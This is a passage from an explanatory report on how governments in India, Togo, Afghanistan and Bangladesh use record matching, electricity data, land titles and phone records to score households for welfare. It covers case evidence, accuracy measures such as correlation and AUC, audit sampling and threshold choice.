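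Officials also rejected Maher Bee, a mother of five, for owning a four-wheeler, although polio had paralysed her husband's left leg and he could not drive. She paid 10 rupees instead of three for a kilogram of rice.

Between 2014 and 2019 Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards and rejected 142,086 new applications, all without notice. Some of these decisions predate Samagra Vedika, so the software cannot have caused all of them. The activist SQ Masood challenged the cancellations in court. The News Minute reported that on 27 April 2022 the Supreme Court ordered the state to verify in the field all of the more than 1.9 million cards it had cancelled under a 2016 central government directive. The judges noted that the state had applied 17 parameters, and said it should have been more cautious.

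The state received 491,899 applications for verification. By July 2022 it had processed 205,734 and approved 15,471, or 7.5%. That rate covers only families who applied, so it doesn't support Pulitzer Center's inference that the state had wrongly rejected at least 7.5% of the cards. Families who didn't apply may include people who had died, moved or become better off. The approvals amount to 0.8% of all the cancelled cards. If 7.5% held for everyone who applied, about 37,000 families would have got their cards back. The true number of wrongful denials could be higher, because some eligible families may never have heard about the verification and because officials often sided with the software even against evidence. The figures also don't separate denials caused by false matches from those caused by other mistakes, such as a wrong income.

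The state argues that the old system was worse. Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in its IT department, told the reporters that in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption, and that departments had tested the software on samples and found it very accurate. In The South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024), Ranjan said that the software filtered out up to 95% of spurious applications, compared with 84% before. The government has also said that the software attaches a vehicle or house to the wrong person in fewer than 5% of cases, and that most of those errors have been corrected.

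The point about discretion deserves weight, since a clerk who decides alone can ask for a bribe or favour a neighbour. But the state published no data for comparing corruption before and after. The 95% figure is the share of ineligible people whom the software catches, and a program that rejected everybody would catch 100% of them. If the "cases" in the other claim are cancelled cards, a 5% error rate would still affect about 93,000 families.

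In a petition to the state's minister for civil supplies, Masood asked the government to verify its beneficiary lists against identity, census and electoral data. He does not object to joining databases as such, but he wants someone to check by hand and the state to tell people when it rejects them. The two sides mainly disagree about whether a match is enough to take away a family's card before anyone has visited.

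Amnesty International argues that governments have a financial reason to set a low cut-off, because a system that finds few fraudsters is hard to justify. It notes that the state's presentation to the World Bank put savings first and mentioned false accusations much later. This is plausible but remains an inference, because no outsider has seen the cut-off. Amnesty International spent a year trying to test EntityMatch, the general product on which Posidex built the system. It planned to submit invented records with a known number of true matches and count the matches the software found, missed or made wrongly. The project stopped because of the price of access. Even a completed test would have measured the general product, not Telangana's settings.

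Telangana kept the software for new ration cards in 2024. It launched cards with QR codes in August 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Telangana CM Reddy launches smart ration cards for 10.5 million families* (2026). A QR code can help show that a card is genuine, but it cannot correct a false match that led to a refusal.

### Identity numbers and electricity accounts

An identity number distinguishes people who share a name if each account is linked to the right number. In India the number is Aadhaar, which the government ties to a person's fingerprints and iris scans. The state of Andhra Pradesh decided to cancel the ration cards of households that used more than 200 units (kWh) of electricity, according to The Hans India's *Andhra Pradesh*, so a household could lose its card if someone else's meter was linked to a member's Aadhaar number.

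In April 2020 a woman named Radha told The Hindu that her family had lost its pandemic aid, including 20 kg of free rice and 1,000 rupees, because five electricity accounts carried its Aadhaar number. In the same report, reproduced by the blog krishjayaprakash (2020), officials told an auto-rickshaw driver that he would lose his ration card over three connections. Three accounts that use 80 kWh each add up to 240 kWh, so a person can exceed a consumption limit even if no single home comes near it. Kumar's *Shock for SC and ST!* gives a rough English version of a report in the Telugu newspaper Eenadu about a person living in a sheet-metal shed whose Aadhaar number carried 21 connections from an apartment block. The details may be inexact, but this case also involves several connections recorded under one Aadhaar number.

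Linking can also introduce errors into ration records. Mahammad Ali Khan, a vegetable vendor in Andhra Pradesh, linked his Aadhaar number to his ration card in 2016 and then stopped receiving rice. His name was no longer on his card, and his photograph was on a card in a city more than 250 km away, according to People's Archive of Rural India's *Fake ration cards or faulty Aadhaar data*.

The West Bengal Food Department's *AAY Single Member Family Verification (Phase II)* (2025) instructs inspectors to check such links by comparing the name on the ration card of a person living alone with the name in the Aadhaar record, and to keep the card active if both names seem to belong to the same person. This should catch obvious errors like Mahammad's. It works less well for a woman who took a new surname when she married, and it cannot distinguish two people with the same name.

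Many tenants have no electricity account. Suppose a landlord rents out five rooms, each using 50 kWh, on one meter in the landlord's name. The landlord appears to use 250 kWh and the five tenants appear to use nothing. The scorer might wrongly treat the tenants as unusually frugal or discard them as missing. Matching by address can also fail, because separate families may share a house. Kumar describes a man who lost free electricity because his father, who lived in the same building as a separate household, also had a connection. Some families deliberately take extra meters to stay in a cheap price band, so several accounts under one name are not proof of an error or a trick.

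### Faulty readings

Even a correctly linked meter can have a wrong reading. *₹1.43 Lakh Power Bill for Thatched House* (Yadagiri, 2026) reports that a family in Telangana received an electricity bill for 143,136 rupees in September 2026. The family had two fans, a television, a refrigerator and three LED bulbs, and had received no bill in its eight months there. Eight months of unbilled use can't explain the sum. By the Pakistani appliance estimates of Agyemang and colleagues, these appliances would use about 1,060 kWh in that time, which would cost about 10,600 rupees at an assumed 10 rupees per kWh. The bill was more than 13 times that. The report does not establish the cause.

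*Andhra woman gets 'high voltage jolt'* describes a bill of 19.9 million rupees for an empty house, which the company blamed on a technical fault when it installed a new meter.

A billing system can catch some of these errors before the bill goes out. From September 2026, Tamil Nadu's electricity company holds back a household's bill if the reading is more than 20% above the previous cycle's, and its officials have three working days to check the meter. According to *Over 20% hike in power use?* (Guruvanmikanathan, 2026), the rule at first covers only homes that used more than 500 units in July or August, so a home that went from 600 units to more than 720 would trigger it. This suits a company worried about complaints from its largest customers, but a welfare office would need a different rule. Salma's apparent jump from 160 to 210 kWh is a rise of 31%, but the rule would not apply because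 her use is below 500 units. The rule also doesn't cover sudden falls, which can make a well-off home look poor.

If a meter reading differs sharply from the one for the same month a year earlier, a scorer can leave it out of the score until someone has checked it.

### Phones

A call log doesn't show who was holding the phone. The operator knows who registered the SIM and the lender knows which number the applicant gave, but someone else may have made the calls.

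Suppose Salma's brother bought the family's SIM, Salma uses it by day to order drinks, and Karim uses it in the evening to look for work. If a lender searches by registered name, it finds nothing for Salma and may add the family's calls to her brother's file. If it searches by number, it finds the right phone but mixes two people's calls, and a score that rewards a wide circle of contacts will be too high for both. Such a score will be too low for someone who keeps three SIMs to get cheap rates on each network, because the lender sees perhaps a third of that person's calls.

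Having the applicant enter a code sent to the phone proves only that they have access to the handset that day. It doesn't show who made last year's calls, and the operator may have reissued the number since then. The lender should also ask who else uses the phone and, if several people do, leave out the call data instead of lowering the applicant's score.

### What a land title measures

In land records, the name on the title is often clear but the person's actual holding is not. India's land administration is supposed to record ownership, possession, tenancy, extent, classification and use, according to the parliamentary Standing Committee on Rural Development and Panchayati Raj's *Digital India Land Records Modernization Programme (DILRMP)* (2026). Several teams have compared the records with actual conditions on the land.

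Many registered owners are dead. Administrative Staff College of India's *Quality of Land Records* (2024) found that heirs had not updated the record for between 4% and 37% of plots in five villages in Chhattisgarh and Kerala. A search for an heir's name will miss this land, even if he farms all of it, and the dead owner's name may match a living stranger's.

Joint ownership is a second reason a land title can differ from the actual holding. *Evaluation of Quality of Land Records* (2025), a draft report on Haryana in northern India, covered 100 plots in two villages. Families or groups held 84 of them jointly, and for 54 of these the owners had divided the land by private agreement that no record shows. Only 51 of the 100 records matched the situation on the ground. The researchers found plots by moving from one contact to the next, so the percentages may not hold for the state. They also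 describe a problem for software that reads only the owners' column. After a sale, Haryana's clerks put a reference number in the remarks column and don't enter the buyer as owner until they next revise the register, which happens every five years, so the software would assign the plot to the seller.

Telangana, by contrast, lists a single holder on 99% of its land records. If four siblings inherit eight acres and the registry enters only the eldest, a scorer would count eight acres for the eldest and none for the other three, though each has a claim to two.

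Rao, Katiyar and Moid (2025) interviewed 1,079 owners or their relatives in two Telangana villages for *Evaluation of Quality of Land Records in Telangana*. Of the respondents, 78.2% said that ownership on the ground did not match the record, particularly where several people shared the land, while 94.8% saw no difference in area. Researchers in Maharashtra found nearly the opposite when they drew a stratified random sample of 100 plots, interviewed the occupants and measured each plot (The Leap Blog, 2017). Owners' names were largely right, and the recorded areas were less accurate (The Leap Blog, *Do digitised land records mirror reality*, 2018).

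Differences in method probably explain part of this. An owner in Telangana, which was last surveyed between 1936 and 1949, may never have measured the land and would have no reason to doubt the official figure, so the measured areas from Maharashtra are better evidence on size. The two states may really differ on ownership, but the Telangana question also asked about buildings and shared holdings, which made a "no" more likely. Ideas for India's *Impact assessment of Digital India Land Records Modernisation Programme* reports large mismatches in ownership, possession, use, area and debts in a random sample of 50 plots in each of two subdistricts of Himachal Pradesh.

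Some registers contain land that does not exist. Deccan Chronicle's *Massive discrepancies identified between Sethwar and Dharani land records* reports that Telangana's digital register listed nearly 600,000 acres too many, because officials had created extra sub-plot numbers that matched no actual plots.

Land titles also leave out tenants. Andhra Pradesh and Kerala have a column for tenancy in their registers but leave it blank. In 2017, Telangana stopped letting tenants apply for a land passbook, which farmers need for state aid, according to Citizen Matters' *Updating land records in Telangana*. Tenant farmers therefore did not qualify when the state began paying farmers through Rythu Bandhu, according to People's Archive of Rural India's *Linking welfare distribution to land records*. The same gap would help a tenant in a poverty score, because someone who rents and farms ten good acres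 would appear landless.

Land area is a poor guide to income in any case. Two irrigated acres may yield two harvests a year, while five stony acres may yield nothing. Registers sometimes record the type of land but often not how people use it. In the Haryana sample, 12 plots had houses or other non-farm uses, and the crop inspectors had recorded only three of them. The made-up formula that scored Salma's household adds 30 for any land, so it would add the same amount for each of these plots.

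Identity numbers would help with namesakes here too. Chhattisgarh has attached Aadhaar numbers to 77% of its land records, while Haryana has attached none. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary*, the parliamentary committee wants every state to finish attaching them, with owners' consent, and to send owners an automatic message when anyone requests a change. These measures would protect against fraud, but they wouldn't correct records that are still in a dead person's name.

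### Auditing the links

An auditor can estimate how often links are wrong by drawing a random sample of the matches that the software accepted and sending someone to each address. For a car, the field worker asks to see the applicant's identity document, traces the registered owner from the number plate and checks whether the two are the same person. For a plot, the worker asks who farms it and measures it, as the Maharashtra team did. Comparing names at a desk is not enough, because a clerk could easily mistake Syed Ali and Syed Hyder Ali for the same man.

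The auditor should decide in advance which groups to compare, such as people with common names, tenants, women, or, where the law allows it, religious and caste groups. A simple random sample may contain too few people from a small group, so the auditor samples each group separately.

| Group | Accepted matches | Checked | Wrong | Estimated wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common names | 2,000 | 200 | 60 (30%) | 600 |
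| Other names | 8,000 | 200 | 10 (5%) | 400 |
| All | 10,000 | 400 | | 1,000 (10%) |

Weighting each group's error rate by its share of the full list gives an overall error rate of 10%. Dividing the 70 errors by the 400 checks gives 17.5%, which is too high because common names make up more of the sample than of the full list. The samples are small, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 37% for common names and from 3% to 9% for the others. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance, and the overall rate doesn't show it.

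Field workers will not find some families, and the auditor must not count those families' matches as correct. If workers could not trace 20 of the 200 people with common names and found 60 wrong matches among the rest, the report should give a range of 60 to 80 wrong matches.

An auditor who checks only accepted matches can't tell how many the software missed. The auditor also needs to sample applicants whom the software matched to no car and find out how many own one. Both figures are needed to judge a proposal to move the cut-off, because raising it reduces false matches but increases missed ones.

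These checks should happen before any family loses anything. Telangana could have visited 400 families in 2016, but in 2022 the Supreme Court had to order it to check over 1.9 million ration cards.

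## Training and testing a score against survey data

Once the records are matched to the right people, the scorer needs a survey to find out how well they reveal who is poor. Interviewers measure the living standards of a sample, and the scorer checks whether the score ranks those people in roughly the same order. In *Poverty Mapping*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) review attempts to estimate poverty from satellites, phones and social media, but still call surveys difficult to replace because surveys ask directly about consumption, health and schooling. They say a yearly Demographic and Health Survey in one country usually costs 1.5 to 2 million dollars.

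Researchers have tested call detail records against surveys in several countries. Emily Aiken and Joshua Blumenstock took part in the main tests in Togo, Afghanistan, Bangladesh, Malawi and Côte d'Ivoire. Much of the evidence therefore comes from one group, which also helped design the Togolese and Bangladeshi aid programmes but has published results both for and against the method.

### From a survey to a score

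In 2023 the charity GiveDirectly and the government of Bangladesh set out to give 30,000 taka (about $300) to each of the poorest 21% of households in part of Cox's Bazar district. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) uses the programme to compare several ways of finding those households. Interviewers listed about 106,000 households in 201 villages, then asked a random sample of 5,006 in detail what they ate and spent money on. The study used consumption per person in this sample as the reference measure for the comparison.

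The researchers then asked each household for consent to use its phone records. They sent the four mobile operators the numbers of those who agreed, along with a program that turns call logs into statistics. The operators' staff ran the program and joined its output to a redacted copy of the survey, so the researchers never saw a raw call log. The operators' records included at least one number for 94% of households.

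Consent is harder to obtain when a government applies the finished score to everyone. In Togo, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues obtained consent from the people they interviewed by phone, then used their trained models to estimate the consumption of roughly five million subscribers (*Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data Can Improve the Targeting*, 2021). Asking each of those subscribers in person would cost nearly as much as visiting them to collect the data for a proxy means test.

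The statistics the program computes are called features. For a month of Salma's phone use, they might be 240 calls, 31 contacts, four towers and 12 top-ups averaging 20 units each. The Bangladeshi study used 1,578 features, covering calls, texts, contacts, movement between towers, top-ups and mobile data. The features most closely related to consumption included how people topped up, how often they used mobile data, how many numbers they were in contact with and how they moved around.

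Training software then looks for combinations of features that go with high or low consumption. The Bangladeshi team used gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees. One tree might separate people who top up by more than 50 units at a time from those who don't, then split each group by the number of towers used. Each new tree reduces the errors left by the earlier ones.

With 1,578 features and a few thousand households, some features will correlate with consumption by chance. For example, the better-off people in the sample might happen to call more on Tuesdays. A model that relies on such accidents will look accurate on the households it was trained on but fail on others, so the researchers trained on a random 75% of households and measured accuracy on the remaining 25%. They repeated this with 100 different splits to see how much the result depended on which households they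 held out.

In smaller samples, researchers often use cross-validation instead. They divide the households into, say, ten groups, train on nine and predict the tenth, and repeat until every household has a prediction from a model trained without its survey answers.

Both methods test the score on new people in places the survey covered. A government that wants to use the score in other districts should hold out whole districts from training, because a model can learn that people whose calls go through a certain tower tend to be poor, which doesn't help where the towers are different.

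### Reading a correlation and an AUC

Suppose interviewers surveyed seven households that the training software never used, and the poverty line is 100 per person.

| Household | Spending per person, by survey | Score from phone records |
|---|---|---|
| Amina | 70 | 84 |
| Noor | 85 | 95 |
| Salma | 90 | 112 |
| Tariq | 110 | 90 |
| Leila | 130 | 105 |
| Omar | 160 | 140 |
| Huda | 210 | 120 |

Salma's score is too high because she phones many suppliers for her stall, and the model associates having many contacts with wealth. Tariq's is too low because he makes most of his calls through an internet app. The scores also range only from 84 to 140, while actual spending ranges from 70 to 210. Proxy means tests compress estimates towards the middle in the same way.

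Pearson's correlation measures how closely scores and spending follow a straight line. It is 0.71 here, and its square, about 0.5, is the share of the variation in spending that a straight line through the scores accounts for. Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each number with its position in the list, is 0.79. It better suits an office that pays the lowest scorers until the money runs out, because that office needs only the order. Both correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation.

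The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a score separates two groups. The curve plots the share of poor households selected against the share of other households selected at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen poor household has a lower score than a randomly chosen household that is not poor. The table has three poor households and four others, which makes 12 pairs. Amina scores lower than all four others, Noor lower than three and Salma lower than two, so 9 of the 12 pairs are in the correct order and the AUC is 0.75. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation would give 1.

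An AUC doesn't show what happens at a particular threshold. If the office can pay three households, it pays Amina, Tariq and Noor, and Salma gets nothing. The exclusion and inclusion errors are both one in three. They are equal whenever an office selects exactly as many households as are poor, and many studies select that number so that one percentage describes both errors.

### What phone records predict

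Most tests of phone data cover one country and one measure of poverty. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) applies the same analysis to four countries, with around 2,000 features and three types of model, and reports how well the best model did on people left out of training.

| | Afghanistan | Côte d'Ivoire | Malawi | Togo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
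| People | 528 | 773 | 5,469 | 4,345 |
| Sample | Villages in one province | National | Five largest cities | National |
| Survey | In person, 2018 | By phone, 2023 | In person, 2024 | In person, 2018–19 |
| Phone records | 3 months | 1 month | 3 months | 3 months |
| Correlation with asset index | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

An asset index summarises in one number what a household owns, such as a radio, a motorcycle or a proper toilet. If two people are picked at random, the one with the higher score also has the higher asset index 70% of the time in Togo and 56% of the time in Afghanistan, on the same bell-curve assumption as for Pakistani electricity use.

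The models did much worse on other measures of hardship.

| What the model tried to predict | Correlation across the countries |
|---|---|
| Asset index | 0.20 to 0.59 |
| Multidimensional poverty | 0.29 to 0.57 |
| Consumption | 0.09 to 0.54 |
| Household size | 0.13 to 0.34 |
| Mental health | 0.01 to 0.23 |
| Food security | 0.04 to 0.17 |
| Income | −0.01 to 0.03 |

Phone records, like electricity use, therefore track lasting wealth much better than present need. If Karim finds no building work this month, his family may go short of food while its contacts, cell towers and top-ups stay much the same. Such a score would be little better than random selection for a programme meant to help families who are hungry now.

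The result for income is harder to interpret because people with informal work often can't state their monthly income accurately, and these errors lower the correlation even if phone use does reflect income. Either way, nobody can use these models to find people with low incomes. The study also surveyed each country only once, so it can't show whether phone records would reveal that someone has recently become poorer.

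The models partly detect where people live. In Togo and Côte d'Ivoire, the two countries with national samples, the correlation with assets was 0.44 to 0.60 nationally, but 0.33 to 0.51 among city dwellers and 0.32 to 0.37 among villagers. The city flats and village houses showed the same pattern for electricity. The lower figure applies to a programme that pays only villagers.

The models with all the phone data clearly outperformed a simple rule that gives each household the average wealth of its area, so location doesn't fully explain their accuracy. The earlier Togolese working paper suggests that location matters more. A model that used only location features reached a correlation of 0.42 with consumption nationally, against 0.46 for all features. The location features included the share of a person's calls made in each of Togo's 40 prefectures, which shows where people travel as well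 as where they live. This may be why they did better than a home address.

In the four-country study, call records alone were nearly as useful as all the data combined, reaching 0.52 in the best case compared with 0.59, while top-up records alone reached 0.32. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 1,000 to 2,000 interviews and more slowly up to at least 4,500.

### Phone scores against the alternatives

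A correlation of 0.4 may be useful if the only alternative is guesswork, but not if the government can interview everyone. The table compares the AUC of each method in three programmes, and its last row shows how the researchers defined true poverty.

| | Togo, 100 poorest cantons | Togo, national | Afghanistan | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone records | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Poorest areas first | 0.59 to 0.64 | 0.66 to 0.68 | | 0.54 to 0.55 |
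| Asset index | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Proxy means test | | 0.85 | | 0.82 |
| Consumption survey | | | 0.71 | |
| Community ranking | | | | 0.58 |
| Reference measure | Proxy means test | Consumption | Official "ultra-poor" status | Consumption |

Togo launched Novissi, an emergency cash programme, in April 2020, when lockdowns stopped many people from working. It had no social registry, and its last census, from 2011, did not record wealth. The first payments went to informal workers around the capital, whom officials identified from the voter register. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues then helped the government and GiveDirectly extend the programme to the countryside, as they describe in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). Officials picked the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas, partly from wealth estimates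 based on satellite images. Within those cantons, the programme used a score from phone records to estimate who was poorest, and it had enough money for 29% of people.

In those cantons, the phone score missed 53% of its target group, the poorest 29%. This was the lowest share among the government's options. Paying everyone in the poorest prefectures would have missed 61%, paying everyone in the poorest cantons 67%, and the original rule for informal workers 78%.

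The researchers couldn't measure consumption in a 40-minute phone interview, so they trained and tested the score against a proxy means test built from 12 household characteristics, which explains only about 48% of the variation in consumption nationally. The AUC of 0.70 therefore measures how well one estimate of poverty agrees with another. To address this, the researchers ran a national simulation using 4,171 households from an earlier survey that did measure consumption. In the simulation, the phone score missed 50% of the poorest 29%, compared with 52% to 55% for the geographic rules and 37% for a proxy means test. Paying farm workers first would have missed 48%.

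The phone score reduced exclusion errors by 4% to 21% compared with geographic rules, according to the paper's summary. These are relative changes, and the reduction in percentage points is 2 in the national simulation and as much as 14 in the poorest cantons. The Togolese AUC figures are calculated by moving the poverty line along with the number of people paid, so they only roughly equal the chance that the score orders a random pair of people correctly.

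*Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2020) tested whether phone records could identify households that an Afghan government programme had selected for support as "ultra-poor". To qualify, a household had to be ranked as extremely poor by its village and meet at least three of six criteria, such as having no productive assets or no adult man earning an income. Among the 535 households that could be matched to their phone records, those records reached an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.73 for an asset index and 0.71 for consumption.

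The paper calls the phone method nearly as accurate as the other two. With about 146 ultra-poor households in the sample, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.05, so the methods may be equally accurate, or the true gap may be somewhat larger. The asset index also had an advantage, since two of the six criteria concerned land and productive assets. Consumption, the reference measure in the national Togolese and the Bangladeshi tests, was only moderately accurate here. A method's measured accuracy depends partly on which kind of poverty the reference measure describes.

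Precision would be much lower in practice than in the Afghan test. Ultra-poor households made up 27% of the matched sample but only about 6% of the villages, because the survey oversampled them. At the study's threshold, the phone model selected 42% of ultra-poor households and about 22% of the others. Among 1,000 village households, 60 of them ultra-poor, the same threshold would select 25 ultra-poor households and about 205 others, a precision of 11%. The AUC would still be 0.68, because it doesn't depend on how common poverty is.

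The results from Bangladesh are the least favourable to phone data. Of the poorest 21% of households, the phone score identified 32%, a community ranking 26%, a proxy means test 52% and a lottery 21%. The programme covered only three sub-districts, so it lacked the contrast between rich and poor regions that helps a national score. The reference measure was consumption per person, which tends to be lower in large families, and the proxy means test included family size, which call logs do not record. The proxy means test also had ideal conditions, since the researchers fitted it to the same survey that supplied the reference measure. In normal use its data would be older.

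The community ranking may have done badly because the villagers were judging something other than consumption. The organisers asked groups of 12 to 25 residents to identify the households with the lowest socioeconomic status, and the residents chose widows and widowers more often than the phone score or the proxy means test did. If residents know that a widow has troubles that her spending doesn't show, a test against consumption counts choosing her as an error. Respondents were also 35 percentage points more likely to call the community ranking fair than to call the phone method fair. This comparison is rough, because the phone-based payment was about $300 and the community one $9, and the organisers had explained almost nothing about how the phone method worked.

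Combining methods helped only in Afghanistan, where the phone score, assets and consumption tended to misjudge different households, and a model using all three reached 0.78. In Bangladesh, adding phone data to the proxy means test did not help, probably because the test was already much more accurate than the phone score.

Screening with phone data costs less than a proxy means test because, once a model exists, scoring another household costs almost nothing, while a proxy means test needs a visit to each one. For the Bangladeshi programme, Aiken and colleagues estimate that screening would cost $177,900 with a proxy means test and $46,600 with phone records. Nearly all of the $46,600 would pay for the consumption survey that both methods need. Selected families would get $229 each with the proxy means test and $236 with phone records. To weigh money against accuracy, they counted a dollar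 as worth more to a poorer family. By this measure, the proxy means test achieved 58.5% of the benefit of perfect selection, and phone records 45.1%. In Togo, where interviews cost more and the phone score was more accurate, phone records did slightly better, with 68.1% against 65.7%.

The study uses these results to estimate which method would suit the social assistance budgets of 95 countries. The proxy means test would be better in the 66 that spend more than $51 for each household they would have to screen, and phone data would be better in the 10 that spend less than $15. The better method in the other 19 depends on whether costs and accuracy are closer to Togo's or Bangladesh's. The Togolese figures probably favour phone data too much, since they leave out every household without a matched phone.

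### People without phone records

A score based on phone records can't be calculated for a person who has no phone. How much this matters depends on who lacks a phone and on what officials do when a person has no score.

In Bangladesh, only about 4% of surveyed households had no phone, and they were not poorer than the others. They consumed an average of $6.49 per person a day, against $6.15 for households with a phone. In Togo, by contrast, only about 65% of people interviewed in the 2018–19 survey owned a phone. In rural areas, 71% of men owned one but only 33% of women did. Households that gave no phone number consumed $1.75 per person a day, against $2.56 for those that gave one. The households that gave no number may have had no phone or may have refused to share it.

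Aiken and colleagues tested the fairness of the Novissi score by comparing each household's place in the phone ranking with its place by actual consumption. The score didn't rank women systematically too high or too low, and they found no large differences by ethnic group, religion, age or type of household. They also compared the share of each group that a method would pay with the share that was poor. No method matched the two for every group, and rules based on geography produced the largest mismatches. But the analysis covered only the 4,171 households, out of 6,171, whose phones they could match. It therefore doesn't measure the exclusion of people, such as rural women, who couldn't be paid because they had no phone.

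Novissi also missed people at other steps. Applicants needed a voter card, had to know about the programme, and had to register through a text menu on a phone, which took four attempts on average. About 40% of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register, and 72% of those who tried succeeded. If poor people tried and succeeded at these average rates, then out of 100 poor voters about 40 tried to register, 29 succeeded, and the score selected 14. Even a perfect score would have reached only roughly 29 of the 100.

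Some people who own a phone have no usable record. In Togo, 27% of registrations came from SIMs that didn't appear in the earlier call records, probably because people had just bought them or seldom used them. In Afghanistan, the researchers had data from only one operator. Of the 2,814 households in the full survey, 472 had no phone and 1,807 used a different network or a SIM that was inactive during the study.

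Officials must decide where to rank households without phones, and the Afghan study shows how much the choice can matter. In a simulated programme with records from every operator, 84% of households had a phone. When households without phones were put first in the queue, the phone method had an AUC of 0.68, close to the 0.72 for assets and 0.70 for consumption. When they were put last, it did only slightly better than a random draw. Phone ownership was a useful signal there, since 72% of ultra-poor households had a phone, compared with 88% of the others. In the Bangladeshi villages, putting households without phones first would have favoured households that were no poorer than their neighbours. This rule also gives people a reason to hide a phone.

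A safer approach is to send an interviewer to households without records. If 4% of 100,000 households have none, the 4,000 visits would cost $5,000 at $1.25 each, the cost of a short interview in Bangladesh, or $16,000 at the more typical $4.

### Comparing a score with the survey it learned from

In September 2026 the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur announced results from a similar system for Andhra Pradesh. The Family Score sorts households into categories of socioeconomic well-being. According to Webindia123's *IIT Kanpurs AI-powered family score could redefine how governments identify welfare needs* (2026), which carries the institute's release, the developers trained a group of models on about 15 government datasets. They then calibrated the models, adjusting them until their output agreed with scores from a statewide survey. The state can then update the scores without new interviews.

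The release doesn't name the datasets or the survey. Andhra Pradesh had launched a door-to-door count of every household in December 2025, which officials described as a step towards a single source of household information, according to The South First's *AP's Unified Family Survey* (2025). That count may be unrelated to the survey in the release. The choice of datasets matters because each can contain different errors. If electricity accounts are among them, the score could inherit mistakes such as the 21 connections recorded under one person's Aadhaar number.

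Rediff's *IIT-Kanpur AI System Identifies Welfare Beneficiaries Using Government Data* (2026) reports that the institute also said its models can outperform conventional surveys. The release gives no accuracy figures, and comparing the models with the survey that calibrated them couldn't support the claim. Such a comparison counts the model as wrong wherever the two disagree about a family, so the model can at best match the survey.

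A model can still be more accurate than the survey it was trained on. Suppose the survey's figure for each family's spending is off by about 20 units, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and 50 surveyed families have records like Salma's. The errors mostly cancel when averaged over the 50 families, so the average is typically off by only about 3. The model then estimates the average spending of such families quite accurately, but it gives all 50 the same figure. For individual families, it is more accurate than the survey if the survey's random errors are larger than the real differences among those families, and less accurate if they are smaller. A model can also be more accurate than a survey that is several years old because its data are newer.

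Errors that all families make in the same direction don't cancel out. If families hide some income from interviewers because they fear losing a benefit, the model learns to underestimate income.

To find out whether the survey or the model is better at identifying poor households, the state needs a third measure that is more accurate than both. It could send trained interviewers to 1,000 random households to record everything they consumed, as the Bangladeshi team did, in the same months as the survey. The state could then count how many of the 300 poorest households by recorded consumption are also among the 300 rated poorest by the survey, and do the same for the model.

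| Of the 300 poorest by detailed interview | Households |
|---|---|
| Both the survey and the model found them | 110 |
| Only the survey found them | 70 |
| Only the model found them | 85 |
| Neither found them | 35 |

The model found 195 and the survey 180, but this is weak evidence that the model is better. They differ on 155 households, of which the model alone found 85 and the survey alone found 70. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in four. The state would need several thousand detailed interviews to detect a difference of this size reliably. The project's second phase will include a large validation and calibration exercise across the state. That exercise can test whether the model is better only if it includes a measure of this kind, separate from the scores used for calibration.

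The 1,000 households should also include some that are missing from the databases. The institute says it can produce a score for about 13.5 million of Andhra Pradesh's 17.2 million households (78%). The model can't score the other 3.7 million, though interviewers can visit them. If the state paid only households with a score, and poor households were as likely as others to be missing, it would leave out at least 22% of poor households however accurate the models were. The share would be higher if the missing households were poorer than average, as those without a phone number were in Togo.

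## Setting a threshold for suspicion

Poverty is common where governments score people for aid, so even a mediocre score reaches many poor families. Scores used to detect wrongdoing usually target something rare. The base rate is the share of a population that has the hidden attribute. When it is low, most of the people a score flags can be innocent, even if the score flags only a small share of all innocent people.

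### A calculation with assumed figures

Suppose an electricity company has 650,000 customers, and 1,000 of them illegally grow cannabis indoors. The plants need strong lamps, so police treat high electricity use as a sign of growing. At the threshold the police choose, the company flags 80% of growers and 2% of other customers.

| | Growers | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 12,980 | 13,780 |
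| Not flagged | 200 | 636,020 | 636,220 |
| Total | 1,000 | 649,000 | 650,000 |

Precision is 800 out of 13,780, or about 6%. Of every 17 flagged households, 16 grow nothing.

The 2% is the share of innocent households that the company flags. People often take it to mean that a flagged household is 98% likely to be guilty, but that is wrong because there are 649 innocent households for every grower.

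The flag is still evidence, since it raises the chance that a customer grows cannabis from 1 in 650 to about 1 in 17. That may justify looking at the house from the street, but not an accusation. If 20,000 customers grew cannabis instead of 1,000, 56% of the customers flagged by the same score would be growers.

### What a lower threshold adds

Lowering the threshold flags more growers and more innocent people, but the two numbers rise at different rates. The next table again uses 1,000 growers, with plausible assumed values for the share of each group flagged at each threshold.

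| Monthly threshold | Growers flagged | Others flagged | Precision | Innocent households added per extra grower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 kWh | 300 | 325 | 48% | |
| 5,000 kWh | 550 | 1,947 | 22% | 6 |
| 4,000 kWh | 700 | 5,192 | 12% | 22 |
| 2,800 kWh | 800 | 12,980 | 6% | 78 |

The last column matters most to someone deciding whether to lower the threshold again. Lowering it from 4,000 to 2,800 kWh flags 78 innocent households for each additional grower, although the average at 2,800 kWh is 16 per grower. Few ordinary homes use 7,000 kWh in a month, but many large or badly insulated ones use 3,000.

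The right threshold depends on what happens to flagged people. If the police think that finding one grower is worth troubling up to 20 innocent households, they should stop at 5,000 kWh, because the next step would trouble 22 for each additional grower found. In general, flagging a household makes sense when its chance of guilt exceeds C / (B + C), where B is the benefit of a correct flag and C is the harm of a wrong one. With B at 20 and C at 1, that is about 5%. A search of someone's home does far more harm than a letter, so it requires a much higher chance of guilt, which means a different threshold or more evidence.

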